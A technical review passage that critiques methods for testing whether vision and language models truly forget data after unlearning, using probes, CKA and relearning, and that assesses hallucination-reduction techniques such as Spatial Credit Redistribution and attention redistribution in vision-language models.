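Duplicate questions can also spoil a test. MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark with pictures, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 unique questions. A random split therefore puts about half of the forget questions in the retain set too, where the model learns them again. Coding errors were harder to notice. When the researchers deliberately trained for only one epoch, or omitted the mask that limits which tokens count towards the loss, the run finished normally but the model no longer had any special memory of the forget set.

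After fixing these problems, Khan and colleagues produced 234 unlearned models from three LLaVA-type models, using six methods at three learning rates. In 170 of them, accuracy on the retain set stayed at 70% or higher. Among these 170, lower forget-set accuracy usually meant that the model's scores were closer to those of the retrained reference. Stronger updates overshot the reference, damaged retained knowledge and reversed the ranking of the methods. GEMMU's rankings also depended on the learning rate, but GEMMU had no retrained model to check them against.

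### Asking differently and asking again

The easiest test is to ask the model new questions about the information targeted for erasure, because this requires no access to the model's internals. If the model answers correctly more often than one that never learned the information, it can still produce it. A wrong answer shows only that the question asked no longer elicits the information.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question matters because a model may learn to avoid a particular letter. Khan and colleagues trained additional LLaVA models with shuffled options, then reordered the options of forgotten questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The unlearned models answered 25% of them, compared with 6% for the retrained reference. Guessing would normally score well above 6% on multiple-choice questions, so these figures are more useful for comparing the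 models than as ordinary accuracies.

Asking the same question many times can also bring an answer back. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* tested text-only models on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. After unlearning with NPO, 18.6% of single answers contained the right information, down from 26.7% in the original model. But at least one of 64 random samples was right for 75.9% of questions, compared with 84.3% originally. After unlearning with RMU, that figure was 96.7%, higher than in the original model. A model that had never read about the authors would also be right occasionally in 64 attempts, and the paper doesn't test one, so these figures don't distinguish surviving knowledge from lucky guesses.

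Membership inference is an attack that uses a model's confidence to infer whether an example was in its training data. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success was almost unrelated to the gap between the unlearned model's accuracy and the reference (rank correlation −0.14, 95% interval −0.33 to 0.06). A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that unlearning has reproduced the effect of retraining.

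### What a linear probe can recover

To use a linear probe, a researcher freezes the unlearned model, trains a linear classifier on its hidden states for some labelled examples, and tests it on others. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) did this with image classifiers that had unlearned one class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The table gives accuracy on the unlearned class, first from the model's own output and then from the probe.

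| | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% | 3.8% | 73.6% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 0.2% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 67.2% |

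The random-label method trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, and SalUn does the same but changes only selected weights. UNSIR trains the model on noise that maximises its error on the class to be forgotten, then repairs the damage. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set.

All five methods seem to forget the class, yet a probe recovers most of it. Gao and colleagues call this an illusion of unlearning, but their control limits that conclusion. The retrained model never saw a labelled example of the class, yet a probe on its features still reached 77.4% on CIFAR-10. This is possible because features learned for ships and birds also help to describe aeroplanes, and the probe learns the missing class from its own labelled examples. Random labels, SalUn and UNSIR left more information in the CIFAR-10 features than the control had, but SCRUB and NegGrad+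 did not. On CIFAR-100, every method scored below the control.

A probe's score can't be interpreted without a retrained control, and the control's score can vary widely between studies. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, probe accuracy on the forgotten class after retraining was 45.1% in *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) and 91.8% in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026). The studies trained their networks and probes differently. An unlearned model with a probe accuracy of 80% would therefore fail when compared with the first study's control but pass when compared with the second's.

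At a minimum, researchers should train the same probe on a model that was never trained on the forget set. An untrained network provides a second baseline, showing how much the probe can do with simple colours and textures. The test examples must be new to the probe and include cases without the target, because a probe can find every instance of the target by predicting it everywhere.

These controls matter more when a probe could learn the knowledge from general visual features, such as what a bird looks like, than when it couldn't, as with a private person's address. If a probe recovers an address that was absent from the probe's training data, the information very probably came from the model. When a well-controlled probe fails, it shows only that this kind of probe can't read the information at that layer.

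### A final layer that turns away from the class

Gao and colleagues also explain how a classifier can stop reporting a class that it still represents. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class gather around an average, $\mu_k$, and the final layer's weight vector for that class, $w_k$, points in nearly the same direction. The model chooses the class whose weight vector best matches the image's features. Suppose that gradient ascent lowers the score for class $k$ while the features stay fixed. Under idealised assumptions about the original classifier, the new weight vector is

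$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

which points away from the class. For example, if $\mu_k = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the new vector is $(-0.5, 0)$. An image of the class has the same features as before, but its score for the right label falls from 1 to −0.5. A new linear probe can simply use $(1, 0)$ again.

The measurements fit this account. After unlearning, the weight vectors of the retained classes still matched their class averages, but the forgotten class's vector did not. The researchers then changed only the final layer, using random labels on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to zero on the forgotten class and stayed at 93.4% on the others, compared with 92.9% when the whole network was trained. Because the features were exactly those of the original model, these results show that the ordinary measures of forgetting and retention can't show whether unlearning changed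 the features.

### Does it matter which weights change?

SalUn selects the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, assuming that these matter most for the class to be forgotten. Habbati and colleagues tested this assumption in ResNet-18 image classifiers. They applied the same random-label training to the weights SalUn selected, to an equally large random selection, and to all weights. To measure recovery, they averaged the features of five examples of the forgotten class and counted how often other images of that class lay closest to this average.

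| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's selection | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random selection | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| All weights | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, all three versions left the forgotten class far more recoverable than retraining did, and the choice of weights made no meaningful difference. The selected weights were also hardly specific to the class. Those SalUn selected for one class overlapped with those it selected for another about as much as with weights selected using the retain set.

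The apparent success in the CIFAR-100 column is weak evidence, because even an untrained network scores almost as high as the retrained one. A linear probe still recovered 92.5% of the forgotten class after SalUn, compared with 87.4% after retraining.

Habbati and colleagues then froze the last block and the final layer, where most of the gradient normally falls, and trained only the earlier layers. The model still stopped outputting the class. On CIFAR-100, recovery from five examples rose to 59.0%, although the linear probe's accuracy hardly changed (92.2%). The result of the five-example test therefore depends heavily on which layers training changes, and a method can match the retrained model on this test without making the class less separable. The experiments don't cover transformers or multimodal models, so they don't show whether neuron selection in methods such as MANU has the same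 weakness.

### A feature below its threshold

The small network in *Hidden not Deleted* shows another way to hide a feature. It compresses 16 artificial features into four numbers and tries to reconstruct them. The output for feature B is

$$\hat{x}_B = \max(0,\ s + b), \qquad s = u_B \cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $u_B$ a weight vector and $b$ a constant called the bias. The output stays at zero until the score $s$ is larger than $-b$, so the bias sets a threshold. Training can silence B by lowering $b$, even if $s$ still responds to B.

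Suppose an input with feature B has a score of 0.6 and an input with the opposite feature, A, has a score of −0.6. With a bias of zero, the outputs are 0.6 and 0. If training lowers the bias to −0.8, the sums become −0.2 and −1.4, so both outputs are zero. Restoring the bias to zero returns B's output to 0.6 and leaves A's at zero.

The researchers tested this on 100 networks in which A and B point in opposite directions. They kept the encoder fixed, trained each network to suppress B, and then restored only B's original bias. The area under the ROC curve for detecting B rose from 0.505, about chance, to 0.815. Recovery was partial, and at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

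The researchers also tried replacing the thresholded output with the absolute value of the sum. In the example, this gives 0.2 for B and 1.4 for A, so the output rises most when B is absent. In the experiment, the area under the curve fell to 0.159. Inputs without B were an essential control because the output also returned for inputs with B, which would have looked like recovery if only those inputs had been tested.

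*Hidden not Deleted* doesn't claim that large models work this way. The fixed encoder preserved B's representation by design, and the repair needed access to the network's internals and a bias saved before suppression. Adding one trainable layer reduced recovery to 0.538. With GELU, a smooth alternative to the sharp threshold, suppression made B's output much smaller but hardly affected detection (0.851), so there was nothing to recover by restoring the bias.

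### Probes that write the answer

A generative probe has to write the answer rather than choose from a short list of labels, as a linear probe usually does. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives each layer a new decoder that turns the layer's hidden states into word probabilities. Each decoder starts as a copy of the unlearned model's decoder. The researchers train it on 80% of the forget-set questions, keeping the rest of the model frozen, and test it on the other 20%.

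In text-only models, these probes usually recovered more information after unlearning than the models' own answers revealed. The tests covered several unlearning methods and used TOFU, news articles from the MUSE benchmark and the biology questions from WMDP. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, the model answered 2004 after NPO, but a probe at layer 28 of its 32 layers gave the correct year, 2005.

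How much knowledge appears to remain after RMU depends on the type of probe. In ELM's experiments, linear probes found little trace of the answers to WMDP questions, but the generative probes recovered a substantial amount. They recovered more after RMU than after NPO or its variant SimNPO, even though RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the three. A model can therefore do badly on multiple-choice questions while its hidden states still hold enough information to write part of an answer.

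According to the paper, the gap exists because the decoder is insensitive to certain directions. The decoder's word scores are $Wh + b$, and adding the same number to every score leaves the word probabilities unchanged. Suppose three words have the weight vectors $(2, 1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, -1)$. The first token of the running example, $(3, 4)$, then gives them scores of 10, 6 and 2. Removing the token's concept component changes it to $(0, 4)$ and the scores to 4, 0 and −4. The differences between the scores stay the same, so the model predicts the same words with or without the concept. A new decoder with different weights could easily be used to detect the concept.

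For a real decoder the insensitivity is rarely perfect. The paper measures it by $\varepsilon$, the largest amount by which a step of length 1 along the direction changes any word's score, after subtracting the best common shift. If the secret determines the average position $\mu_S$ along that direction, and random variation in the hidden state is independent of the secret, then

$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

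where the left side is the information about the secret $S$ in the next word $Z$, given the preceding text $C$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a variance of 4, the bound is 0.04, which is close to nothing. The paper's lower bound on the information in the hidden state is not directly comparable, because it doesn't treat the preceding text as known.

The mathematics shows that a decoder can hide information, but it doesn't show that unlearning causes this, and the paper doesn't report $\varepsilon$ for the unlearned models. A successful probe at layer 28 is also consistent with later layers discarding the information before it reaches the decoder. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence for suppression somewhere after the probed layer than for suppression in the decoder specifically.

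The probes also need a stronger control, which is to run the same probe on a model trained only on the retain set. The paper calls the probes lightweight, but a decoder for Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights (4,096 for each of 32,000 tokens). TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so if the split was by question, the probe couldn't simply copy the test answers but could infer them from training answers about the same author. Without the control, the results show that the forgotten answers are recoverable, but not how much of the recovery depends on what the unlearned model kept.

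### Comparing hidden states with retrained models

Another approach compares the unlearned model's hidden states with those of a retrained model. The individual numbers can't be matched directly, because two networks may represent the same thing in different directions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead checks whether both networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two networks' hidden states for the same images, after subtracting each network's average, then

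$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}.$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of images, and the formula is the cosine similarity between the two matrices. A value of 1 means the matrices are equal up to scale.

Yong and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, each from a different random start. The differences among the ten show how much variation is normal. On forget-set images, the CKA between two retrained models was usually between 0.78 and 0.84. None of the seven unlearning methods fell within that range. The table shows five of the methods, with the results of a linear probe and of the relearning test described in the next subsection.

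| | Output accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy on forgotten class | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% | – |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 0.800 | 45.1% | 44–48 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 0.517 | 46.0% | 4–5 |
| SSD | 0.0% | 0.603 | 70.2% | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 0.630 | 70.2% | 15–16 |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 0.627 | 83.4% | – |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 0.087 | 74.7% | not reached |

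Which method looks best depends on the test. SCRUB's probe accuracy is almost identical to that of retraining, but its CKA is lower than the original model's. POUR-P has one of the highest CKA values among the unlearned models, but also the highest probe accuracy.

The disagreement arises partly because a low CKA with a retrained model doesn't show that the forgotten information is still there. Misdirection can destroy information in hidden states while making them quite unlike the retrained model's. In their proof that output tests are insufficient, for example, Yong and colleagues take a retrained model and add the same vector, which the final layer ignores, to the features of every forget-set image. This changes the features but not the outputs, and the only information it adds is that the image belongs to the forget set.

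Yong and colleagues describe their test as one-sided. A result outside the normal range shows that the model differs detectably from retrained models, but a result inside the range means only that this measure found no difference, so the model may not have forgotten completely. To check the procedure, they applied it to another retrained model, which fell inside the range for CKA, as expected.

Khan and colleagues found a similar conflict in vision-language models. They averaged the hidden states of the image and question tokens at the second-to-last layer and measured their distance from those of the retrained reference. Of the 170 models that kept their retained knowledge, 132 were closer to the reference in accuracy than the original model was, but 159 were further from it in their hidden states. As with CKA, this distance doesn't show whether any forgotten answer remains. A probe of the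 image tokens could test for that, but the experiments don't include one.

### How quickly knowledge returns

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train the unlearned model on part of the forget set. If the model quickly recovers the forgotten knowledge, that suggests it still had some of it. But any capable model can learn from examples, so researchers need to compare its speed with that of a model that starts without the knowledge.

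Yong and colleagues compared unlearned classifiers with retrained ones by training each on five images of the forgotten class and counting the epochs until it recognised at least 90% of new images of that class. Seven of the ten retrained models reached that level, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD reached it in 25 to 35 epochs in all three runs, and POUR-D in 15 to 16 epochs in two of three. Both also kept more than 76% accuracy on the other classes, whereas the retrained models fell to between 36% and 58%. This is good evidence, though from few runs, that SSD and POUR-D left some useful information about the forgotten class in the model.

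SCRUB relearned the class fastest, in 4 to 5 epochs, but by then its accuracy on every other class had dropped to zero. It was probably giving the forgotten label to every input, which makes its speed meaningless. Amnesiac never relearned the class within the limit, although a probe could identify the class in 75% of cases. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove removal either, because training may fail to use information that a probe can detect.

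The text-only experiments in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* do not include a retrained model for comparison. After 75 steps of training on a small part of the forget set, models unlearned with SimNPO scored 78.9 on reproducing the MUSE news articles, compared with 56.3 for the original model before unlearning. Because their score was well above the original model's, the extra training must have taught them something new as well as restoring what they had lost.

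### Pushing forgetting into the hidden layers

If suppression happens near the output, an obvious remedy is to include earlier layers in the training objective. Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), the method in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, does this with the generative probes. It first finds the probes $\phi^*$ that best recover the forget set from several layers. It then updates the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

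$$L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{\ell} L_{\mathrm{probe}}^{(\ell)}(\theta, \phi^*),$$

where $L_f$ is the NPO loss, $L_r$ the retain loss and $n$ the number of layers with probes. The minus sign rewards the model when even the best probe makes mistakes. On the smaller model, PARS used layers 8 to 14, which reach back to the middle of the network. On Llama 2 7B it used layers 24 to 30, all in the last quarter.

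PARS made relearning less effective on the news articles, but the gains are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports reductions of 61% for verbatim text and 19% for facts, compared with SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. In the results table, verbatim text scores 41.3 with SAM and 26.8 with PARS, a reduction of 35%, and facts score 50.1 and 45.3, a reduction of 10%. On TOFU, where the paper claims perfect forgetting, 13.0% of answers were still right, and after relearning PARS scored 20.4%, the same as NPO. PARS also made the model assign a very low probability to the forget-set text. Its score on one membership test was −104.6, while all the others were between −6.3 and −1.8. Such an extreme value might reveal which texts the developer wanted to remove.

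Gao and colleagues take a simpler approach for image classifiers. They replace each weight vector in the final layer with the average features of its class, so the model can't appear to forget a class through changes to that layer alone. With UNSIR on CIFAR-10, this lowered probe accuracy on the forgotten class from 85.3% to 31.2%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 91.8%. With random labels, it mostly prevented forgetting, and the model still recognised 80.7% of the forgotten images. On CIFAR-10, the random-label and SalUn versions had probe accuracies of about 85%, compared with 77.4% after retraining, although Gao and colleagues say that their versions consistently leave less information than retraining. *Erase at the Core* (2026), which Habbati and colleagues group with methods that edit intermediate layers, also aims to change representations directly.

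Retain-set training can also weaken a hidden feature without targeting it. *Hidden not Deleted* tested this by letting the encoder change after suppression and training only the outputs for the other 15 features. B's encoder vector shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025. When the researchers removed B from the inputs, the length stayed at 0.2. B occurs independently of the other features, so it can only disturb their reconstruction. Under simplified assumptions, the extra error is

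$$L(v) - L(0) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^\top H v,$$

where $v$ is B's vector, $\sigma_B^2$ the variance of B, $n$ the number of features, and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training lowers this error by shrinking every part of $v$ that affects the other outputs.

Even this did not remove B completely. A linear probe fell to about chance (0.508), but a more flexible probe built from decision trees still reached 0.718, so a test with only a linear probe would have missed the remaining signal. That signal was fragile, since the decision-tree probe also fell to about chance (0.506) after the researchers added a little random noise to the hidden state.

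### When suppression is enough

Suppression can be enough when outsiders can only query a model, and Yong and colleagues accept that output measures remain useful in that setting. The suppression must still withstand reworded and repeated questions. Khan and colleagues cite studies in which apparently forgotten information returned after altered prompts, fine-tuning, reduced numerical precision or targeted interventions. Of these methods, someone limited to queries can use only altered prompts.

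The results from retrained classifiers support a second argument against requiring every probe to fail. If a probe can learn a class from the features of a model that never saw it, removing all such features goes further than retraining would. Removing them may also damage other knowledge, because the model uses the same features for other classes. For a privacy request, the fairer requirement is that a probe recover no more from the edited model than from a retrained one.

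## Redistributing activation across image patches

Spatial Credit Redistribution (SCR) is intended to stop vision-language models from inventing objects. Samin and colleagues developed it because they think models hallucinate when a few image patches dominate the hidden states, so that the rest of the picture has too little influence and the model relies on what usually appears in such scenes. SCR slightly shrinks the hidden states of the dominant patches and adds a fraction of each one to the surrounding patches. Unlike ProjectAway, which subtracts the direction of one object, SCR doesn't target any object or fact.

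### Credit and its entropy

The diagnosis uses a measure called spatial credit. For an image token $i$ with hidden state $h_i$, it is

$$c_i \propto \left\lVert \frac{\partial \log P(y \mid I, Q)}{\partial h_i} \right\rVert \cdot \lVert h_i \rVert_2,$$

where $P(y \mid I, Q)$ is the probability of the answer $y$ given the image and the question. The first factor measures how much a small change to the token would affect the answer. The second is the token's length. Dividing each credit by the total gives shares $p_i$ that add up to one, and the entropy of these shares measures how evenly the tokens share the credit:

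$$H_{\mathrm{credit}} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy is zero when one token has all the credit and 6.36 when LLaVA's 576 image tokens share it equally. A value of 4 corresponds to equal credit for about 55 tokens and none for the others.

Samin and colleagues report that in early layers, a token's length alone has a correlation of 0.72 with its credit, so they use length as a substitute that is easier to compute. Some of that correlation is due to the definition of credit, which has length as one of its two factors. They also report a correlation between entropy and hallucination that averages −0.65 across six models, ranging from −0.58 for Qwen2-VL-7B to −0.72 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Models hallucinated in 24.5% of cases when entropy was below 4, compared with 14.0% when it was higher.

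The second correlation may look stronger than the underlying relationship. The test set has 1,000 questions, but the published p-values are consistent with only about 30 data points per model. That suggests the researchers correlated averages over groups of questions, which usually gives higher values than correlating individual answers. The researchers also acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show that low entropy causes hallucination. For example, a cluttered picture could both concentrate the credit and make the question harder.

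### The two passes

SCR runs the model twice. The first pass leaves the hidden states unchanged and records the attention from the question's tokens to each image patch, averaged over all attention heads in layers 8 to 16. SCR then selects the 32 patches that receive the most attention as sources. It skips the outermost rows and columns because some patches there may be attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention but contribute little to the answer.

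The second pass edits the residual stream after each block in the early layers. For most models these are layers 0 to 15, for LLaVA layers 0 to 11, and for Chameleon-30B layers 0 to 20. With $\lambda = 1.10$, each source $s$ and each neighbour $n$ change as follows:

$$h_n \leftarrow h_n + (\lambda - 1)\,h_s, \qquad h_s \leftarrow \frac{1}{\lambda}\,h_s.$$

Every neighbour thus receives a tenth of the source's hidden state, and the source keeps 91% of its own. A source has up to eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. A patch can't be both a source and a neighbour, and if two sources share a neighbour, it goes to the one with more attention.

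The diagnosis is about credit, but SCR selects its source patches by attention, and the two can differ. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that real and hallucinated objects receive nearly the same amount of attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also argue in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (2026) that attention alone can't reliably separate hallucinated from correct output, and they add gradients to their measure. Credit also includes a gradient, but SCR doesn't compute it when choosing patches.

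### Redistribution with three tokens

In the running example, let the first token be the source and the other two its neighbours. The concept again lies along $t = (1, 0)$. A single application of SCR gives:

| Token | Hidden state before | Hidden state after | Length | Component along $t$ | Component ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ (source) | (3, 4) | (2.73, 3.64) | 5 → 4.55 | 3 → 2.73 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
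| $h_2$ | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.4) | 1 → 1.36 | 1 → 1.3 | 1 → 0.96 |
| $h_3$ | (0, 1) | (0.3, 1.4) | 1 → 1.43 | 0 → 0.3 | 0 → 0.21 |
| Sum | | | 7 → 7.34 | 4 → 4.33 | |

If length is used as a proxy for credit, the entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.93, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. The activation mass and the summed concept component also rise. The third token, which had no concept component before, now has one.

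Shrinking the source has little immediate effect, because the next block normalises its input. Most of the immediate change comes from what SCR adds to the neighbours.

"Redistribution" is also a loose name for an operation that adds more than it takes away. For a source with $n$ neighbours, the sum of all hidden states changes by

$$\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} - 1 + n(\lambda - 1)\right) h_s.$$

With $\lambda = 1.10$ and eight neighbours, this is $0.71\,h_s$. The factor is slightly above zero even with a single neighbour. Samin and colleagues found that the total length of the hidden states increased by 51% on average (48% to 56% across models).

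A 51% increase probably requires repeated edits. A single application can raise the total by at most 71% of the sources' share, so the 32 sources would need to hold at least 72% of the activation mass to produce this increase in one application. Ignoring the blocks' own contributions, the source keeps only $1.1^{-16}$, or 22%, of its original state after 16 layers, while each neighbour receives a total of 86% of it. The researchers' statement that a source retains 91% of its activation is therefore true only of a single layer.

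The SCR step itself doesn't destroy information. Anyone who knows which token was the source can multiply it by 1.1 to restore it, then subtract a tenth of the result from each neighbour to restore those too. For the second token, this gives $(1.3, 0.4) - 0.1 \times (3, 4) = (1, 0)$.

### Results on questions and captions

The main test uses the adversarial part of POPE, which has questions about absent objects that would fit the scene. Samin and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with "yes". The table shows this rate for seven models. In the "random sources" version, SCR chooses its 32 patches at random. CRoPS is a competing method that compares the model's predictions with those it makes when visual or text information is missing. The last column gives the CHAIR-S score for captions before and after SCR.

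| Model | No edit | Random sources | CRoPS | SCR | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 19.5% | 16.3% | 14.5% | 13.5% | 12.3% → 7.1% |
| Chameleon-30B | 18.2% | 15.4% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 10.8% → 5.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.8% | 16.0% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 10.2% → 5.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.5% | 14.9% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 9.1% → 4.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 18.5% | 15.1% | 13.9% | 12.9% | 8.9% → 5.2% |
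| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 8.2% → 4.0% |
| InternVL2-7B | 15.8% | 13.2% | 10.8% | 11.2% | – |

SCR improved every model by a similar amount, 4.6 to 6.0 percentage points. It also reduced CHAIR-S by 41% to 51%, while the captions' CIDEr score, which measures their similarity to human captions, fell by at most 0.8 points.

CHAIR scores for captions depend heavily on the set-up, so they are useful only for comparisons within each study. In the SCR experiments, the unedited LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIR-S score of only 10.2, far lower than in the ProjectAway and HulluEdit experiments. Its CHAIR-I score was 7.1, well below the 12.4 reported for the best combination of methods for LLaVA-1.5 in *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (2026).

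SCR doesn't match or beat every competing method on every measure, although Samin and colleagues claim that it dominates them all when hallucination, caption quality and speed count together. CRoPS had a lower hallucination rate on two models, though it lost about four CIDEr points. DoLa, which compares predictions from early and late layers, added 38 milliseconds, while SCR added 43 to 56. SCR adds this delay only once per answer, so it matters little for a long caption but more for a one-word reply. A faster version of SCR trains a small network to predict the sources without the first pass. It adds only 6 to 11 milliseconds, but its hallucination rate is about 1.3 points higher.

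The comparison with CRoPS also depends on the researchers' own implementation of it. They found no public code for CRoPS or VLI, another competitor, so they implemented both from the published descriptions. As a check, they reproduced the published results of two other methods to within 0.3 points, but those methods had official code, so this is little evidence that the CRoPS and VLI implementations are faithful.

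### What the controls support

About half of SCR's benefit doesn't depend on which patches it selects. When source patches were chosen at random, Chameleon-7B's hallucination rate fell by 3.2 points, compared with 6.0 when SCR used attention to choose them. Across the seven models, random selection achieved between 49% and 61% of the full effect. The researchers call attention-guided selection essential, but the results show only that it helps. Copying hidden states between neighbouring patches seems to help even when the source patch isn't especially important.

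Another test on Chameleon-7B varied which patches around the source receive activation. The hallucination rate was 13.5% with eight neighbours, 16.5% with only the four that share an edge with the source, and 18.2% when SCR also reached patches two steps away. Samin and colleagues conclude that diagonal neighbours carry meaningful spatial information. But SCR adds half as much activation with four neighbours as with eight, and more with the larger neighbourhood, so the test can't separate the effect of location from that of quantity.

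The researchers also added random noise, which raised the entropy to 5.2 but increased the hallucination rate to 25.5%. They take this as evidence that SCR works by spreading meaningful content. The result also shows that higher entropy is not enough to reduce hallucination, which weakens the case for entropy as the cause. SCR helped most when entropy was low, by 9.8 points below 3.5 and 2.4 points above 4.5, but the models made more errors on low-entropy inputs to begin with, so there was more to correct.

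Independent work offers mixed support for the diagnosis. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Model with Depth and Spatial-Aware Key-Value Refinement* found that models describe images more reliably when neighbouring image tokens are coherently aligned. That fits the idea of sharing content between neighbours, although it isn't a test of SCR. Zhang, Quan and colleagues, in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, also link hallucination to attention sinks among the image tokens, but they address it by strengthening those sinks in the early layers. If concentrating attention can also reduce hallucination, concentration by itself is probably not the problem.

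### Which errors does SCR prevent?

A model can lower its hallucination rate on POPE simply by answering "no" more often. Half of the questions are about objects that are present, so *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) warns that a general shift in the share of "yes" answers can reduce one type of error while increasing the other. Samin and colleagues don't report that share, but it follows from their other figures if their 1,000 questions are balanced in the usual way. The share of present objects that the model misses is

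$$\text{miss rate} = 2(1 - \text{accuracy}) - \text{hallucination rate}.$$

For Chameleon-7B, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 86.2%, so the miss rate fell from 20.1% to 14.1%. SCR would then reduce misses and false positives equally, which would rule out a simple preference for "no".

The figures are suspiciously regular, however. Accuracy and hallucination rate add up to between 99.5% and 99.8% in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and method. That would require the models to miss present objects almost exactly as often as they report absent ones, whichever method is used. A more likely explanation is that the column labelled "hallucination rate" contains the overall error rate. The figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B also differ from other measurements. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) found that the model answered "yes" to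 57.9% of adversarial POPE questions and had an accuracy of 82.2%, which implies a hallucination rate of 25.7% and a miss rate of 9.9%. The SCR figures for the same model give 18.8% and 19.4%.

If the column contains overall errors, SCR still made the models more accurate, but the POPE results don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer invented objects. The caption results would then be the main evidence on that point.

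The breakdown of SCR's remaining errors also fits this explanation. Of these errors, 56% involve objects near the image edge, 26% involve very small objects and 18% involve similar-looking neighbouring patches. An absent object has no size or position, so the first two groups probably consist mostly of present objects that the model missed. The edge errors occur because SCR never selects the outermost patches as sources. Small objects have weak signals that the additions can dilute. SCR changed about 15% of all answers, and roughly 30% of those changes made a right answer wrong.

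Samin and colleagues revised their paper in March 2026, and parts of the older text seem to remain. They now base the main argument on an empirical finding and several design principles, but a later passage still refers to three formal propositions. They report seven models and five benchmarks in the abstract but six models and two benchmarks in the conclusion, where they call work on two of the other benchmarks "ongoing". SCR needs an independent replication because of the odd pattern in the main results, but no other group appears to have published one by October 2026.

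### Moving attention while keeping its total

Redistribution can conserve its total if it acts on attention weights, which add up to one for each receiving token. Chan and colleagues sort the tokens into three groups: the image, the user's question, and the system tokens, which are everything before the image. System tokens often get more than 70% of the attention, although many contribute little. Let $\alpha_s$ be the attention on the system tokens and $\alpha_r$ the attention on one of the other two groups. Proportional redistribution sets the first to zero and divides it between the others according to what they already have:

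$$\alpha_s' = 0, \qquad \alpha_r' = \alpha_r + \alpha_s\,\frac{\alpha_r}{\sum_{r'} \alpha_{r'}} = \frac{\alpha_r}{1 - \alpha_s}.$$

If the system tokens have 0.7 of the attention, the image 0.2 and the question 0.1, setting the system tokens' weight to zero and rescaling the rest gives the image 0.67 and the question 0.33. The weights still add up to one, but the hidden states can change length because the tokens that gain attention may have longer or shorter value vectors than those that lose it.

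The researchers applied this to the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers. On adversarial POPE, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1%, but the share of "yes" answers fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. By the same calculation as before, the hallucination rate fell from 25.7% to 10.4%, while the miss rate rose from 9.9% to 19.4%. Accuracy improved by only three points, so the 15-point drop in the hallucination rate, far larger than SCR's, overstates the improvement when considered alone.

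The change lowered accuracy on other questions, from 90.4% to 88.7% on POPE questions with randomly chosen absent objects and from 79.0% to 72.8% on MME, which includes questions about landmarks and works of art. Chan and colleagues suggest that late attention to system tokens encourages the model to use a coarse summary of the picture, which is enough to recognise a landmark but not to notice that one plausible object is missing.

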